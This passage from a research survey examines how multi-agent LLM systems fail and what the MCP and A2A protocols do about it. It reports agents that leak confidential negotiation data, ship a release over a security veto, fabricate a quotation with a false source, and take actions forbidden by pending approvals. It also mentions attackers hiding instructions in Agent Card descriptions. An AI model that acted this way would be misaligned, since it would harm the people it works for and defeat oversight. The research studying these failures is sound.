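Replacing the lead agent changed the outcome score, but replacing the specialists made no consistent difference, because the score depends on a final document that the lead writes. The score can miss misconduct for the same reason. In one scenario, a vendor and its client negotiated over a breached service-level agreement, a contractual promise about matters such as uptime. Both agents filed the same $24,000 credit, and the settlement passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed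 the vendor's confidential finding about the cause of one incident to avoid paying for it, and none of the checks covered confidentiality. A separate review of the messages gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 for disclosure. Higher scores seem to mean worse leaks, since a seller's agent that gave away its lowest acceptable price in another run got 9.

A²-Failures can't show how often the exchange is to blame. Analysis agents did much of the tagging, with humans checking the tags that mattered most, and Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims only about which failures occur, not their rates. The finding that receivers didn't re-check claims is still strong, since one clear counterexample would have refuted it. But receivers couldn't have checked many of those claims, which concerned private files they had no way to open.

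### Discussions that don't correct a mistake

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams that discuss a question over several rounds before answering. They ran 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, mostly with open-weight models of modest size. The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round. An automated pipeline labelled the errors in those 3,211 discussions, and its labels matched human annotators' labels well on a sample of 200.

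Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed discussions, and failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. The first figure is partly true by definition, since a discussion that contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has not recovered. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful discussions, using a prompt that hid the outcome, and a comparison with these is more informative.

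| Error | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Teams that succeeded made as many reasoning errors as teams that failed, so those errors cannot explain the difference. Pitre and colleagues therefore attribute the failure more to correction and consensus than to first-round mistakes. Consistent with this, individual errors were most common in the first round, and consensus errors increased in the second, when the agents first saw each other's answers. A correct minority persuaded the others in 5.8% of discussions and lost to them in 13.5%.

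Giving the agents a tool to retrieve evidence helped more than any other change. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, it reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and made premature consensus and wrong framing less common. Many of the teams that settled on a wrong answer had probably done so because no agent had the facts. If so, the label "premature consensus" describes missing information rather than bad rules of discussion. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures.

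### From a label to a cause

The largest failure mode in the MAST category "inter-agent misalignment" is reasoning–action mismatch, in which an agent reasons towards one action and takes another. It accounts for 13.2% of all MAST labels, or two fifths of the group. This mistake isn't about messages, and an agent working alone could make it too. Withholding information, which is probably what most readers imagine under misalignment, accounts for less than 1%. Cemri and colleagues warn that the same surface behaviour can have different root causes, and they consider better communication protocols often insufficient for this group of failures.

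Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, went back to the misalignment traces to find cases where one agent had misjudged what another knew or was supposed to do. They excluded 258 traces of math problems because the "other agent" in them was a proxy that only ran code. Of 242 other traces, 39 contained a clear case. The true number of coordination failures is probably higher, because a trace counted only if it also showed what the better action would have been. In one of the 39, a coding agent entered a time in hours and minutes in a scheduling field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23, and the testing agent didn't catch it. The field's format is public knowledge, so even this clear case looks like one agent's mistake followed by another's.

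If handoffs produce misalignment, runs with more handoffs should have more of it. Rong He tested this on 1,012 of the MAST traces. Misalignment rose clearly with the number of handoffs in Magentic-One and less certainly in ChatDev, while in the other three frameworks the number of handoffs hardly varied. The resulting estimate is that one brief in sixteen goes off-target. However, a run that has already gone wrong tends to repeat steps and log more handoffs, so the failure may be causing some of the handoffs. *Ask Your Advisor*, which uses MAST to compare ways of consulting a stronger model, notes that several misalignment modes can occur only if agents talk, so a system in which they talk more will collect more of these labels. The paper does not treat its labels as evidence of what caused a failure.

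In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) identified, for each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

| Kind of first fault | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| Fabricated fact or result | 26% |
| Misread or ignored observation | 11% |
| Coordination, including handoffs | 8% |
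| Tool or other interface | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4% |
| External environment | 1% |

The same runs received many MAST labels, which were a poor guide to how each failure began. For example, among the 44 runs labelled with wrong verification, the failure began with a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective brief in 2.

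In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, at least one agent had the evidence in its input, but no agent acted on it. This makes missing information a less likely explanation for most of these failures. It doesn't show whether the exchange failed or an agent chose badly, because the evidence could have been in any agent's input, not necessarily that of the agent that went wrong.

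The 8% is the best available estimate of how often failures begin in the exchange, but it is rough. A language model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have no figures yet for agreement among human annotators. Almost all the runs were question-answering tasks from a single collection, and in 92 of the 95 no action affected an outside or shared system. Approvals and other binding conditions matter most when an action has outside effects, so these runs could easily understate how often handoffs lose such conditions.

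The exchange between agents features more prominently in bug reports. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) covers 944 relevant reports from 21 projects. The most common type of problem was in orchestration and execution, and the most frequent causes were in workflow, tool integration and memory. In one report, a manager agent passed on a structured record where the schema expected plain text. But people file bug reports about problems that a code change can fix, so this source probably misses most bad decisions by models.

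### Sorting failures by the three verdicts

A failure mode can have several causes, so the criterion from the previous section can classify individual cases but not whole modes. The cases below come from A²-Failures, except for the derailed task, which comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Failure mode | Case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No re-check | Two agents without web access agree that they can't find out who won a football final | The team lacked the information |
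| Silent lead | The lead declares the commitment letter unavailable without asking anyone | The agent chose wrongly |
| Instruction over evidence | A security reviewer blocks a release, and the release agent ships it anyway | The agent chose wrongly |
| Delegation without integration | A coordinator receives the legal conditions for a discount and doesn't forward them to the agent that updates the customer's record | The exchange failed |
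| Task derailment | A manager gives its team a garbled version of the question | The exchange failed |
| Filing with a request outstanding | The lead files its report before a colleague has replied | Open |

The silent lead knew that a document was missing, had a list of colleagues and was free to ask them, so its silence only looks like a failure of communication. The release case depends on which rules apply. The release agent was following a private instruction from its own side, but the joint procedure required security clearance. Shipping was invalid under that procedure, and the reviewer had told the agent so in a message.

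In the derailed task, the manager had the right question but passed on the wrong one, so the sender was at fault. In the discount case, the coordinator did not forward the legal conditions, which included a 7% limit on price increases at renewal. If a rule required it to forward them, the coordinator broke that rule. Otherwise, the protocol was inadequate in the same way as the booking schema, where the approval field was optional.

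The most promising case for blaming a protocol is that of a lead that files while a request is still outstanding. Leads did this more often in larger teams, which suggests a structural cause. A lead that has heard nothing can't tell whether its colleague is still working, in which case it should wait, or the two of them are deadlocked, in which case it should file. Shekkizhar and colleagues find that current systems cannot distinguish the two situations. A2A's task states would help somewhat, although a stuck agent could remain in the state "working" indefinitely. However, the protocol is not to blame if the lead may file with a note that a reply is outstanding, because that would be valid in both situations.

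Shekkizhar and colleagues also list where they would intervene for each failure mode. They name the model for most of the 20, sometimes together with something else. They name only the protocol for two, filings that contradict each other and actions that nobody can trace to an authorisation. These proposed repairs don't establish where the fault was. For example, a mandatory check would have caught the unread web pages, but the coordinator could have opened them itself.

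### Methods that can only name an agent

A separate line of research tries to automate the search for the culprit, and most of it rules out a protocol from the start. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, writes the task as a function:

(I, t) = f(Ω, τ, q)

Here Ω is the configuration of the system, τ the trace of the failed run and q the user's request. The function returns the responsible agent I and the step t at which the failure began. Any rules for messages would be part of Ω, which is an input, so the function cannot return one of them, whatever the evidence. For the unwanted booking in Lyon, it could return the researcher that left out the approval or the executor that made the booking, but not the optional field. The survey mentions extensions to several agents, several steps or chains of causes, and a chain of causes might include a rule.

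Benchmarks have the same restriction. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators had to name one agent and one step for each failed trace. Their first independent answers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the traces until they were unanimous, so the published labels look more certain than the first judgements were. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps such disagreements in its 289 logs and allows several plausible attributions, but each one still points to a step by some agent. The prompt in *VerifyMAS* (2026) allows only names from a supplied list of agents. It also allows an empty list, which could mean that no agent was at fault or that the method couldn't identify one.

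*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer with what it calls diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single step is decisive. But it still attributes the outcome to the participating agents as a group. If their actions were reasonable, the rules connecting the agents would be an obvious place to look for the cause.

The restriction has already distorted one widely used benchmark, Who&When, which supplied most of Wang and colleagues' runs. It labels each of its 184 failures with a responsible agent and a decisive step. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that in 26 of the 58 runs from a hand-built system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark lists the orchestrator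 as the responsible agent in 4 of the 25 and another agent, usually the one that browses the web, in the other 21. Some of those other agents may well have made mistakes earlier in the run, but a method that correctly reported the crash would lose marks on all 21 runs.

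## Transport, format and meaning in MCP and A2A

A message between agents can fail at three layers. Transport is how the message travels, including whether it arrives, whether it arrives only once, and whether outsiders can read it on the way. Format is the structure that lets the receiver's software find the venue, the price and the date. Meaning is what the message requires of the receiver. Suppose the executor in Lyon gets a record with `"status": "pending"` under approval. Transport has worked if the record arrives complete, and format has worked if the software finds "pending" in the right field. Meaning has worked if the executor correctly understands whether "pending" forbids the booking.

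Ordinary software can check transport and format, but checking meaning usually takes a person or a language model. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) implements the same workflow on each protocol. One agent turns a natural-language description into a formal model. A second runs a parser to check that the formal model follows the modelling language's grammar. A third uses a language model to check that the formal model matches the description, and a draft that passes the parser can still fail this check.

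### How the two standards rate on each layer

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also rates 18 agent protocols on transport, format and meaning, which it calls communication, syntactic and semantic. The ratings are based mainly on the official specifications. Most of the protocols do well on transport and format, but support for meaning is sparse. The ratings for the two main standards follow.

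| Layer | Feature | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Defined channel | yes | yes |
| Transport | Streaming | yes | yes |
| Transport | Security | partial | yes |
| Format | Message schemas | yes | yes |
| Format | Task or session lifecycle | partial | yes |
| Format | Error handling | yes | yes |
| Meaning | Clarifying a request | no | yes |
| Meaning | Shared context | no | yes |
| Meaning | Verifying an interpretation | no | partial |

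The table's clarification ratings, "yes" for A2A and "no" for MCP, overstate the difference between the two protocols. Yuan and colleagues use the request "Book a flight to Springfield", which could mean the city in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts. A2A is rated "yes" because the remote agent can pause the task and ask which one. MCP's "no" seems too harsh, since an MCP server can also return a question before it completes a call. With either protocol, the agent still has to notice the ambiguity and decide to ask.

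### Changing the protocol and nothing else

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how much the choice of protocol matters by swapping protocols in otherwise identical systems. It compared A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora. ANP gives each agent a cryptographic identity and encrypts messages from end to end. In Agora, agents refer to an agreed routine by a short code. The benchmark left out MCP because MCP mainly connects agents to tools.

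The model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B), prompts, workflow and hardware stayed the same, and the temperature was set to 0 to minimise variation in the model's answers. Three of the four scenarios are relevant here. In the queue test, a coordinator gave 1,000 questions to four workers. In the crash test, eight agents in a ring passed questions to their neighbours, and every two minutes the test software killed three agents, which then reconnected. In the third scenario, teams of two to eight agents answered questions about documents from the GAIA benchmark, and a language model judged the answers.

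| Protocol | Time to finish the queue (minutes) | Recovery time after a crash (seconds) | Answer discovery kept after a crash | Average GAIA successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | 40.28 | 8.05 | 92.4% | 5.25 |
| A2A | 40.45 | 8.00 | 98.9% | 9.29 |
| ANP | 47.38 | 8.00 | 87.0% | 7.28 |
| Agora | 54.97 | 8.00 | 81.3% | 6.27 |

Agora took 36.5% longer than ACP to finish the queue. ACP and A2A differed by only 0.035 seconds per request, which was not statistically significant.

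All four protocols recovered from a crash in about the same time, but they differed in how much the share of questions for which agents found answers changed afterwards. That share was only about 15% before the crash. It fell from 14.74% to 14.57% with A2A and from 14.91% to 12.12% with Agora. The prompt encouraged agents to report even partial finds, and Du and colleagues treat the share as a sign that the connections still worked, not as a measure of accuracy.

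The GAIA result is the most surprising, because a model that receives the same text at temperature 0 should give much the same answer whatever protocol delivered it. Du and colleagues credit A2A's light messages and its Agent Cards, but light messages should mainly save time, and the explanation doesn't fit the other three protocols. ANP came second despite its heavier identity and encryption machinery, and ACP, the fastest in the queue test, came last. It seems more likely that some messages arrived late, incomplete or in a different form, since the test software had a 30-second timeout for each message. Some of the gap may also be noise, as the GAIA figures are averages without confidence intervals.

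### How much the SDKs and wrappers contribute

Du and colleagues tested each protocol through a single SDK with a thin wrapper around it. The SDKs were at different stages of development. A2A's was version 0.3.3, from before the 1.0 release, and Agora's was 0.2.0. They plan to compare several implementations of each protocol, but for now a slow protocol and a slow SDK would look the same in their results.

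The wrappers add very little time. With four agents, encoding and decoding a message took between 0.13 milliseconds for ACP and 4 milliseconds for Agora. With 32 agents, Agora took 34 milliseconds. A whole request in the queue test took 9 to 13 seconds, so the wrappers can't account for Agora's extra three and a half seconds. Du and colleagues point to the way ANP and Agora manage sessions. ANP sends many short requests through a few long-lived encrypted channels, and Agora has to select and validate a routine each time. Other SDKs for these protocols might manage sessions faster.

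The crash test is harder to interpret, because Du and colleagues describe its set-up in two ways. In the main text, each protocol keeps its own method of retrying and reconnecting. In the appendix, the wrappers disable those methods and a shared layer handles recovery for all four. If the appendix is right, the test is little evidence of how well each protocol recovers by itself.

Another of their experiments gives some idea of how much the surrounding software matters. ProtocolRouter, a program that picks a protocol for each job, picked A2A for the crash test. Recovery took 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 in the plain A2A run. Du and colleagues present this as an 18% improvement over the best single protocol. Since both runs used A2A, the improvement must come from the software around the protocol or from chance. That improvement is also about thirty times the largest difference between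 the four protocols in the table.

The fourth scenario, a security test, has a similar weakness because Du and colleagues set up Agora with their own strict encryption settings. ANP and Agora offered all five protections tested, and A2A and ACP lacked two, including one against eavesdropping.

### Replacing A2A with a direct relay

Shekkizhar and colleagues made a smaller change in their study of agents that work for different principals. They replaced the A2A bindings, the encodings used to send A2A messages, with direct relays between the agents. Outcomes did not change systematically. They varied with message length and the number of agents, and the failures came from what the messages contained. For instance, agents pasted private data into them or ignored another agent's veto. Shekkizhar and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so it could have missed a modest effect.

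This result is compatible with ProtocolBench because the two studies measured different things. Queue times and crash recovery depend on sessions, retries and connections, which is where the four protocols differ, but a message that takes three seconds longer does not make a legal memo worse. Du and colleagues also made a larger change, switching between four protocols with their own SDKs, while Shekkizhar and colleagues changed only how the messages travelled. ProtocolBench could hardly have detected a failure of meaning that the protocols share, because its agents all worked for one side and followed the same workflow each time.

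The studies seem to disagree only on the GAIA scores, where task success changed when the protocol changed. If late or damaged messages caused the gap, the studies are consistent, because transport affects the outcome when it changes what the receiver gets. An investigator can check this fairly easily by comparing the contents of the sender's and receiver's logs. If the two match, the fault lies in the format, the meaning or one of the agents.

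### Who is asking, and why

An A2A message has no standard place for several facts that a receiver may need. One is the identity of the person asking, which the cloud data company Eon found missing. In an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation, Eon says its data agent's answer can depend on who asked, because teams and regions may define a term such as "active customer" differently and each person may have access to only some of the data. A2A lets the remote agent verify which client is calling, but it has no dedicated field for the person the client is calling for.

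Eon's engineers put the user's identity into the context ID, which normally just groups the messages of one conversation. The remote agent extracts the identity and reads the data catalogue with that user's access token. This works because Eon runs both agents. An outside agent would probably treat the ID as an arbitrary string and answer as if the client had made the request on its own behalf. Version 1.0 of A2A also discourages clients from inventing context IDs unless they know how the server will process them.

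A task also doesn't include its purpose. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, describes how this affects access rules. Rules based on a tool's name cannot distinguish an agent that looks up a customer to answer a complaint from one that looks up the same customer for a sales list. An extension could add a declared purpose, but it would have to prevent clients from getting around the rules by declaring a convenient one. AGNTCY can already enforce general limits on what an agent may do. It is still developing authority limited to a single task, and three parts of a complete approval process do not exist yet.

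AGNTCY offers a product to fill this gap, so it is not a neutral source, and Eon is a single company. But the standards' maintainers see the same need. *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, the Agentic AI Foundation's summary of a discussion in Amsterdam, calls identity and authorization "the next big unlock".

### Where a fact came from

Eon's engineers considered the missing record of sources the biggest gap. If the data agent replies "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", another person can't check the number without knowing how the agent arrived at it. Eon wrote an A2A extension that attaches this information to the answer. A web-style identifier marks the extension, but other companies have no public registry in which to look up what it means, so only clients programmed for Eon's extension can use it.

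Agents can also describe their sources in ordinary text, as they sometimes did in the runs of Shekkizhar and colleagues. In one run, an agent passed on text that a model's search feature had generated and labelled it "Exact retrieved FIFA lines". After another agent objected, it admitted that it had reconstructed the quotation and cited a web address that the search had not returned. A required field for sources could have contained the same false address, but it would have let ordinary software check the address against the search results.

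### Whether "block" is binding

Transport and format both worked in the A²-Failures run where a release agent ignored a security veto. The security agent needed to know whether a new software version contained a malicious package. It asked about the lockfile, which lists exact package versions, but the release agent refused to give the details. The security agent then filed the decision "block", and the release agent filed "ship". The run still scored 0.88 out of 1.

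A2A has no rule that gives the word "block" special force, so the message had the same standing as any other. Its nearest equivalent is the state "authentication required", in which a remote agent pauses its task until it gets a credential or a person's approval. Ghumare explains that, under the specification, entering this state does not authorise anything, and a credential obtained during one pause must not be assumed to cover later messages in the same task. The state lets an agent pause only its own work, so the security agent could have paused its review and the release agent could still have shipped.

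A new field for vetoes would not have solved this, because the release agent could have ignored the field too. Shekkizhar and colleagues would change the mechanism, for example by making the deployment software unable to ship without clearance. The protocol could still define what a veto means. FIPA defined messages by the sender's beliefs, but Predoaia and colleagues describe a tradition in multi-agent research that defines them by the public commitments they create, pass on or discharge. Under that approach, "block" would create a condition on the release that only the security agent could lift. Anyone with the message log could then see that the release agent had violated that condition.

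### Still working, or stuck

A lead agent that can't tell whether another agent is busy or deadlocked may finish its work without an important answer. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a legal task in which a lead and three specialists compared market-share figures. The technical specialist held the most important document, an expert report, and consulted two other agents before replying. The lead waited four times, got an answer from only one specialist, and filed a memo that scored 0.95 without the technical specialist's input. When that specialist tried to send its assessment, the lead was no longer accepting messages.

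In that test system, a wait that timed out produced a notice that no message had arrived. Under A2A 1.0, a client can list its tasks, sorted by when they last changed, and find those that have not changed for hours. A remote agent can send progress updates during a long calculation, but if it sends none, the client can't tell whether the agent is still working or has stalled.

### Votes, dissent and escalation

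In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) checked five protocols for six capabilities that agents would need to make decisions as a group: admitting members, structured debate, voting, recording dissent, escalating a decision to a human, and keeping a tamper-evident log. Full support for a capability earned two points and partial support one. MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12. None of the five protocols had voting, a record of dissent or escalation to a human.

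In one example, five agents have to decide whether a system design meets compliance requirements. They need a message that casts a sealed vote, one that preserves a minority view in the final record, and one that sends the decision to a vice-president if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6. A2A could carry all three as data, but no A2A library would count the votes or detect a deleted dissent, so each team would have to write that software itself.

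Kang and Diponegoro score strictly, giving MCP no credit for its requests for user input because no rule specifies when a decision has to go to a person. A2A's pause for authorisation would presumably get no credit for the same reason. A low score does not always indicate a defect, since A2A's designers meant it for delegating tasks, not for holding votes. The missing escalation rule is more serious, because delegated tasks often need a person's approval.

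### Tool descriptions as part of the contract

In MCP, much of the meaning is in the description a server supplies with each tool. Suppose two servers offer a tool called `book_room`, which takes a venue and a list of dates. One describes it as "Reserve a room." and the other as "Sign a binding contract for a room. Cancelling costs half the price." The argument schemas are identical, and so is the call the model writes. An executor given the second description has good reason to wait until finance approves, while one given the first might treat the call as a free hold.

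The description is therefore part of the contract between server and agent, and a schema check doesn't cover it. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about a tool named `book_flight`. MCP can ensure that the arguments have the right types, but not that both sides agree on what a flight booking involves. If the first server's tool also signs a binding contract, its description is incomplete, and the tool's author could fix that by adding a sentence, without any change to MCP.

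Wording of this kind also affects which tools and agents a model uses. Eon's assistant generates a tool from each remote agent's card, so the agent's description largely determines when the assistant calls it. The engineers found that they needed a separate setting for agents that the assistant should call only when a user names them. In the runs of Shekkizhar and colleagues, the other agents' advertised descriptions and the size of the directory also affected whether an agent contacted anyone. Adding new agents to a team often disrupted routing that had worked before. A description that is clear by itself may thus become ambiguous next to a similar one.

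These observations are about agent descriptions, but a model reads tool descriptions the same way, as text in its context window. This also makes descriptions a security risk. Ghumare reports that attackers can hide instructions for the client's model in the descriptions and sample requests on an Agent Card. A2A 1.0 specifies how a provider can sign its card. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but not that the description is true or complete.

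### One event in two versions of A2A

Format can still cause failures, even though the standards handle it well. Suppose that the venue's sales agent in Lyon pauses the booking to ask whether finance has approved it. Under A2A 0.3, the client receives an event like this, shown without its outer wrapping and the text of the question:

```json
{
  "kind": "status-update",
  "taskId": "task-41",
  "contextId": "ctx-9",
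  "status": { "state": "input-required" },
  "final": true
}
```

Under version 1.0, the same event looks like this:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-41",
    "contextId": "ctx-9",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED" }
  }
}
```

The meaning is the same, but three details have changed. The name of the outer field now identifies the type of event, replacing the `kind` tag. The state has a new name. The `final` field is gone, so the client has to work out from the state whether to expect more. Version 1.0 also drops `kind` from ordinary messages, whereas sample code in *a2a js*, a JavaScript library for the protocol, puts the tag on both a message and the text inside it.

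A client written for version 0.3 might handle the event with a few lines of Python:

```python
if event.get("kind") == "status-update":
    if event["status"]["state"] == "input-required":
        ask_office_manager(event)
    if event["final"]:
        stop_waiting()
```

When the new event arrives, the first line finds no `kind`, so the program skips the rest without reporting an error. The office manager never sees the question about finance approval, and the client keeps waiting. In the client's log, the venue's agent looks slow. A stricter program that required `kind` would crash, which would at least point to the cause.

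A2A's rule on missing version headers should prevent this, because it requires a 1.0 server to answer an old client in the old format or refuse the request. The official Python library can answer in the old format. But a chat client hosted by the Eclipse Foundation dropped support for 0.3 agents when it upgraded to 1.0, according to its release notes. The JavaScript library reached general release on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification, and Eon was still on version 0.3 that August. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, warns that when separate teams maintain the agents, one team's upgrade can break communication with the others.

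A server that sends 1.0 events to a client that never asked for them has broken a clear rule. The fault is in software that does not enforce the rule, not in the specification, and tests can find it. An unanswered question that looks like a failure of meaning can therefore be a parsing error.

### The case for leaving a protocol loose

A2A's designers deliberately left most questions of meaning open for good reasons, one of which was to let more agents connect. Some of Eon's customers, for example, may want to connect agents they built themselves, on software Eon doesn't run and with source code it will never see. With A2A, a customer enters a web address and credentials, and Eon's assistant can use the new agent for the next question. If the protocol had first required everyone to agree on what "active customer" means, few of these agents would have been connected.

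Another reason is that companies want to keep their agents' inner workings hidden. In its guide to version 1.0, the Agentic AI Foundation attributes A2A's few basic objects to this constraint. But secrecy is a reason to avoid only rules about internal states, like FIPA's. A rule about who may lift a veto applies to the messages, which both sides can see.

Ambitious rules have also caused problems in the past. Yuan and colleagues note that the older agent languages, KQML and FIPA's, defined meaning formally and in detail but depended on hand-built vocabularies, which made them rigid and hard to use at scale. More recently, when Predoaia and colleagues built their workflow on MCP, they had to track the conversation and the state of each task in their own code. A2A's added structure handled both but made the implementation substantially more complex. They compared the protocols on a single narrow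 task, so the result doesn't show which is better in general.

Language models can also make up for missing rules. In one negotiation over cloud services that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, the buyer's agent listed the terms it was about to file "so our two copies reconcile line by line" and asked the seller's agent to report any difference first. The two records matched. But another agent, working on a security incident, named the compromised machine correctly in its written report and entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated machine. The protocol did not require either agent to check for such mismatches.

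A2A's official compromise is to keep the core protocol small and allow extensions. Google's *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single approach may not suit every scenario. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its card, and a client can require them, but an extension helps only those who know it. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one for group decisions by June 2026, although A2A would allow it. Yuan and colleagues warn that when the protocol doesn't define what messages mean, developers put that meaning into prompts and wrappers, where it is hard for others to reuse and takes a lot of work to maintain.

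The argument for specifying content loosely is strongest when the content varies from one trade to another, such as what a room booking includes. It is weaker for the few facts that matter in almost any delegation, such as who is asking and whether some condition still forbids the action. Requiring a field for each of these would reduce flexibility only slightly if the field accepted "unknown" as a value.

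## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

Logs rarely show whether a handoff caused a failure, so several groups in 2026 ran experiments that changed the handoff and measured whether the receiving agent acted differently. They found that handoffs lose conditions much more easily than facts. But the results give little evidence that the schema is at fault, and some suggest that the fault lies with the agent that wrote the handoff or the one that read it.

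### Available and binding information

The researcher in Lyon left finance approval out of its message, so that fact was lost. Suppose it had instead written that finance still had to sign off, but that this was a formality and could wait until after the booking. The executor would then know that approval was missing, but not that it was required before the booking, and would probably book anyway.

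Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability, which means the receiver can find a piece of information in the handoff, from operational preservation, which means the handoff also makes clear that the information restricts what the receiver may do. A program that only searched for the word "approval" would not flag a handoff that mentioned approval without making clear that it was required.

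The distinction matters for the aliasing criterion because the deciding fact in Lyon is that nobody may sign while approval is pending. An executor told only that approval is pending can't distinguish a real restriction from a formality.

### How a requirement becomes a remark

Sun and colleagues invented office tasks, such as sharing a document or exporting customer data, each with an unmet condition. A reviewer agent with access to the full policy identified the condition. A second model then wrote the handoff, which had text, a recommended action and status fields. An executor received the handoff, the goal and some notes, but not the policy, and chose from a list of actions. The reviewer had identified the condition in all 1,296 episodes of the main comparison, so a missed condition can't explain the failures.

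They describe each condition by four fields. In the Lyon case, these would be the stop status ("do not sign"), the prerequisite ("finance approves the booking"), the owner who can satisfy it ("the finance department") and a permitted fallback ("ask the venue to extend the hold"). They also scored whether the handoff as a whole still presented the condition as an active restriction.

The control handoffs passed the condition on unchanged. For the others, the experimenters put the writer in a situation that might weaken it.

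| How the writer treated the condition | Restriction weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Compressed it within a fixed schema | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval to someone downstream (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
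| Compressed it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Multi-hop compression damaged the record most, dropping the owner's name in 88.9% of cases. But ownership deferral, which is a problem of roles as much as of wording, led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. In one example, a memory note looked like an authorization, and nobody was assigned to obtain the real one. A message like that gives the executor a reason to proceed, which a message that only lacks detail may not.

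Handoffs could also damage the record before any harm was visible, so checking only the final action could miss the damage. In a separate comparison, light summaries weakened a quarter of the restrictions but led to no forbidden actions. Ordinary two-hop handoffs weakened all of the restrictions, and executors then chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of runs.

These percentages don't estimate how often handoffs fail in practice, because the experimenters deliberately created the pressure. In the multi-hop condition, a single model response simulated the whole chain. Trials with separate agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, showed the same pattern but had only eight episodes per condition. Models also differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of restrictions and never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its thinking mode weakened 64.8% and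 chose one in 58.3% of episodes.

### Two repairs that both work

Sun and colleagues then replayed each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per variant. In some variants they repaired the handoff, while in others they changed only what the executor was asked to do or could see.

| Variant | Executor recognized the restriction | Executor chose a forbidden action |
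|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Handoff repaired, all four fields | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Handoff repaired, except for the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Same handoff, with an instruction to check visible authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Same handoff, with the result of a permission lookup | 82.8% | 0.0% |

A related test used newly written handoffs and repaired one field at a time. Adding only the stop status, which told the executor to stop, reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, but adding only the prerequisite, which told it what was missing, reduced them only to 73.4%. This is the clearest evidence that an agent can have information without being constrained by it.

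The authorization check is harder to interpret. It nearly eliminated forbidden actions, although 95.3% of the handoffs still had a weakened or missing restriction. The failures required both a damaged handoff and an executor that didn't check authorization. Fixing either one prevented them, so the success of one fix doesn't show where the fault lay.

To decide where the fault lies, an investigator has to know what each agent was supposed to do. Sun and colleagues told the baseline executor to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a fallback if it contained an explicit block, and to proceed if it contained only a caveat. An executor that read "approval is a formality" and went ahead was following its instructions. The control handoffs show that the format could carry the restriction, so the fault in this set-up lay with the writer, which had turned a block into a caveat. If the rules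 had also required executors to check authorization before acting, the executor would share the fault for the same message and action.

The experiment thus supports only part of the argument against a protocol. It shows that a better message would have prevented the failure, but not that the failure occurred even though every agent followed adequate rules. The instruction to trust the handoff probably raised the 85.2% figure, since an executor without it might have asked more often.

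Both repairs are useful in practice. A restored record helps every agent that reads it later. A check, though it protects only the agent that makes it, can catch a condition that the writer lost in a way nobody foresaw. The experiment can't show how much either repair would delay work, because every task contained an unmet condition, and an executor that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

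### Facts outlast the limits on their use

A handoff can also include limits on what the receiver may tell others. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 short scenarios in which the next agent needs a fact but must keep something else private. For instance, a coordinator is allowed to know that someone is unavailable, but not that the reason is an appointment with an immigration lawyer.

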